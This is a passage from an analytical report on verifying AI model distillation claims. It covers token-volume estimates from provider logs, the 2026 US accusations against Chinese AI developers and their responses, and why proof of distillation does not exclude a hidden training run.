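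Logs also cannot show that a developer trained on the answers it received. A verifier could test this by comparing how well the student predicts answers sent to the suspect accounts with how well it predicts comparable unpublished answers that the teacher gave to other customers. If the student predicts the suspect accounts' answers clearly better, it probably trained on them. Chen and Du's test also draws its questions from the provider's logs. The provider should not choose the questions after studying the student, because it could pick ones that the student happens to answer in the teacher's style.

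### Is there enough text?

Logs make it possible to check whether a claim of distillation is large enough to explain a model's abilities. The calculation is

text obtained = exchanges × tokens per exchange.

Anthropic does not report the number of tokens per exchange. The US agencies refer to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests about a thousand per exchange, within a factor of ten. The table assumes 2,000 and uses the minimum counts from Anthropic's September report.

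| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Text at 2,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | 300 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | 24 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | 7 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.8 billion |

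In the earlier hypothetical dispute, a new student with 100 billion parameters needed 1.5 trillion tokens from its teacher to replace ordinary training on 15 trillion. Alibaba's 300 billion tokens would be a fifth of that. Alibaba would have had enough if its exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, which is conceivable for long coding sessions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February report come to about 300 million tokens, or 0.02% of what the student needed, so they could not have replaced its main training.

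Teaching a particular skill to a model that is already capable takes far less data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Anthropic says that in its own research it found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

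The volume check is therefore more useful for refuting a claim than for confirming one. A developer with only a few million tokens of a teacher's text cannot credibly attribute all its model's general abilities to distillation. But even having a trillion tokens would not show that distillation took place, because the developer might not have trained on them.

Exchange counts can also overstate or understate the borrowing. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for research and engineering. The counts leave out purchased transcripts and other companies' models, and they don't reflect the effect of using a teacher model as a judge. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can grade a student's long attempt with a few tokens, but the student's developer still needs a large training run and supplies nearly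 all the compute for it.

The volume of AI text in the training data does not separate deliberate from accidental learning either. If 1% of a 15-trillion-token web crawl were AI text, the developer would have collected 150 billion tokens without querying any model, half the estimate for Alibaba. That text would come from many models and cover whatever people chose to post. It would probably contain little of the reasoning that a company keeps hidden, so close imitation of hidden reasoning is better evidence of deliberate extraction than a large amount of AI-like prose.

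Later claims that a model learned from Claude's outputs may need closer checking. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that, according to early results from Anthropic, new safeguards cut the data that distillers could collect by 90% to 99%.

### The accusations and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report named all of these companies except StepFun, and also named Xiaomi and SenseTime.

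The agencies went further than Anthropic by claiming that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a developer can query a rival's model heavily and still get most of its model's abilities from other training. To measure distillation's share, the agencies would also need to know how much other training the companies did.

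Some of the dates do not fit either. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, and dates R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of its models. The general accusation could still be true, but readers should not rely on every detail.

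The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, the figure understates the cost of building the model, but that would not show that DeepSeek had hidden any of its own computing.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. In April, the Chinese embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times in June.

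In private, Chinese officials were less dismissive. According to a US official cited by AsiaOne, at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The same official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

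Both sides have reasons to prefer their own estimate. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and in its February post it argued that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese developers as evidence that the limits don't work. That argument is stronger if more of the progress came from American models. Chinese companies would rather credit their own engineers. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, whom they identify as the former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

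Under an agreement that limited training compute, these interests would be reversed. A developer suspected of a hidden run would want to attribute its model's abilities to distillation, and a provider that exaggerated its losses would help clear that developer. Statements from the 2026 dispute could then be useful evidence, because the companies made them when admitting distillation would have hurt them. A company that had always denied distilling would struggle to explain why it now claimed to have done so.

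### Why distillation does not rule out a hidden run

A developer could secretly train a base model on 15 trillion tokens and then fine-tune it on a billion tokens from a rival's model. Rawat and colleagues' test looks for this kind of final stage, so it might correctly identify the rival's model as the teacher but miss the earlier training, which used nearly all of the compute.

Distillation is also common, which limits what its presence can reveal. Suppose that 80% of developers with a hidden run would have distilled a rival's model as well, while a developer whose distillation defence is true has certainly done so. Proof of distillation then has a likelihood ratio of only

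1 / 0.8 = 1.25

in favour of the defence. Odds of 1 to 4 that the defence is true would rise to about 1 to 3.

The verifier would learn more by repeating the distillation from the checkpoint that preceded it and comparing the resulting model's abilities with those of the released model. For a student with 100 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, this would take 1.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 100 hours on 1,000 H100 chips at half their top speed. If the new model were far less capable than the released one, the distilled text could not by itself account for the released model's abilities. If it were nearly as capable, the verifier would still have to find out how the developer had trained that checkpoint.
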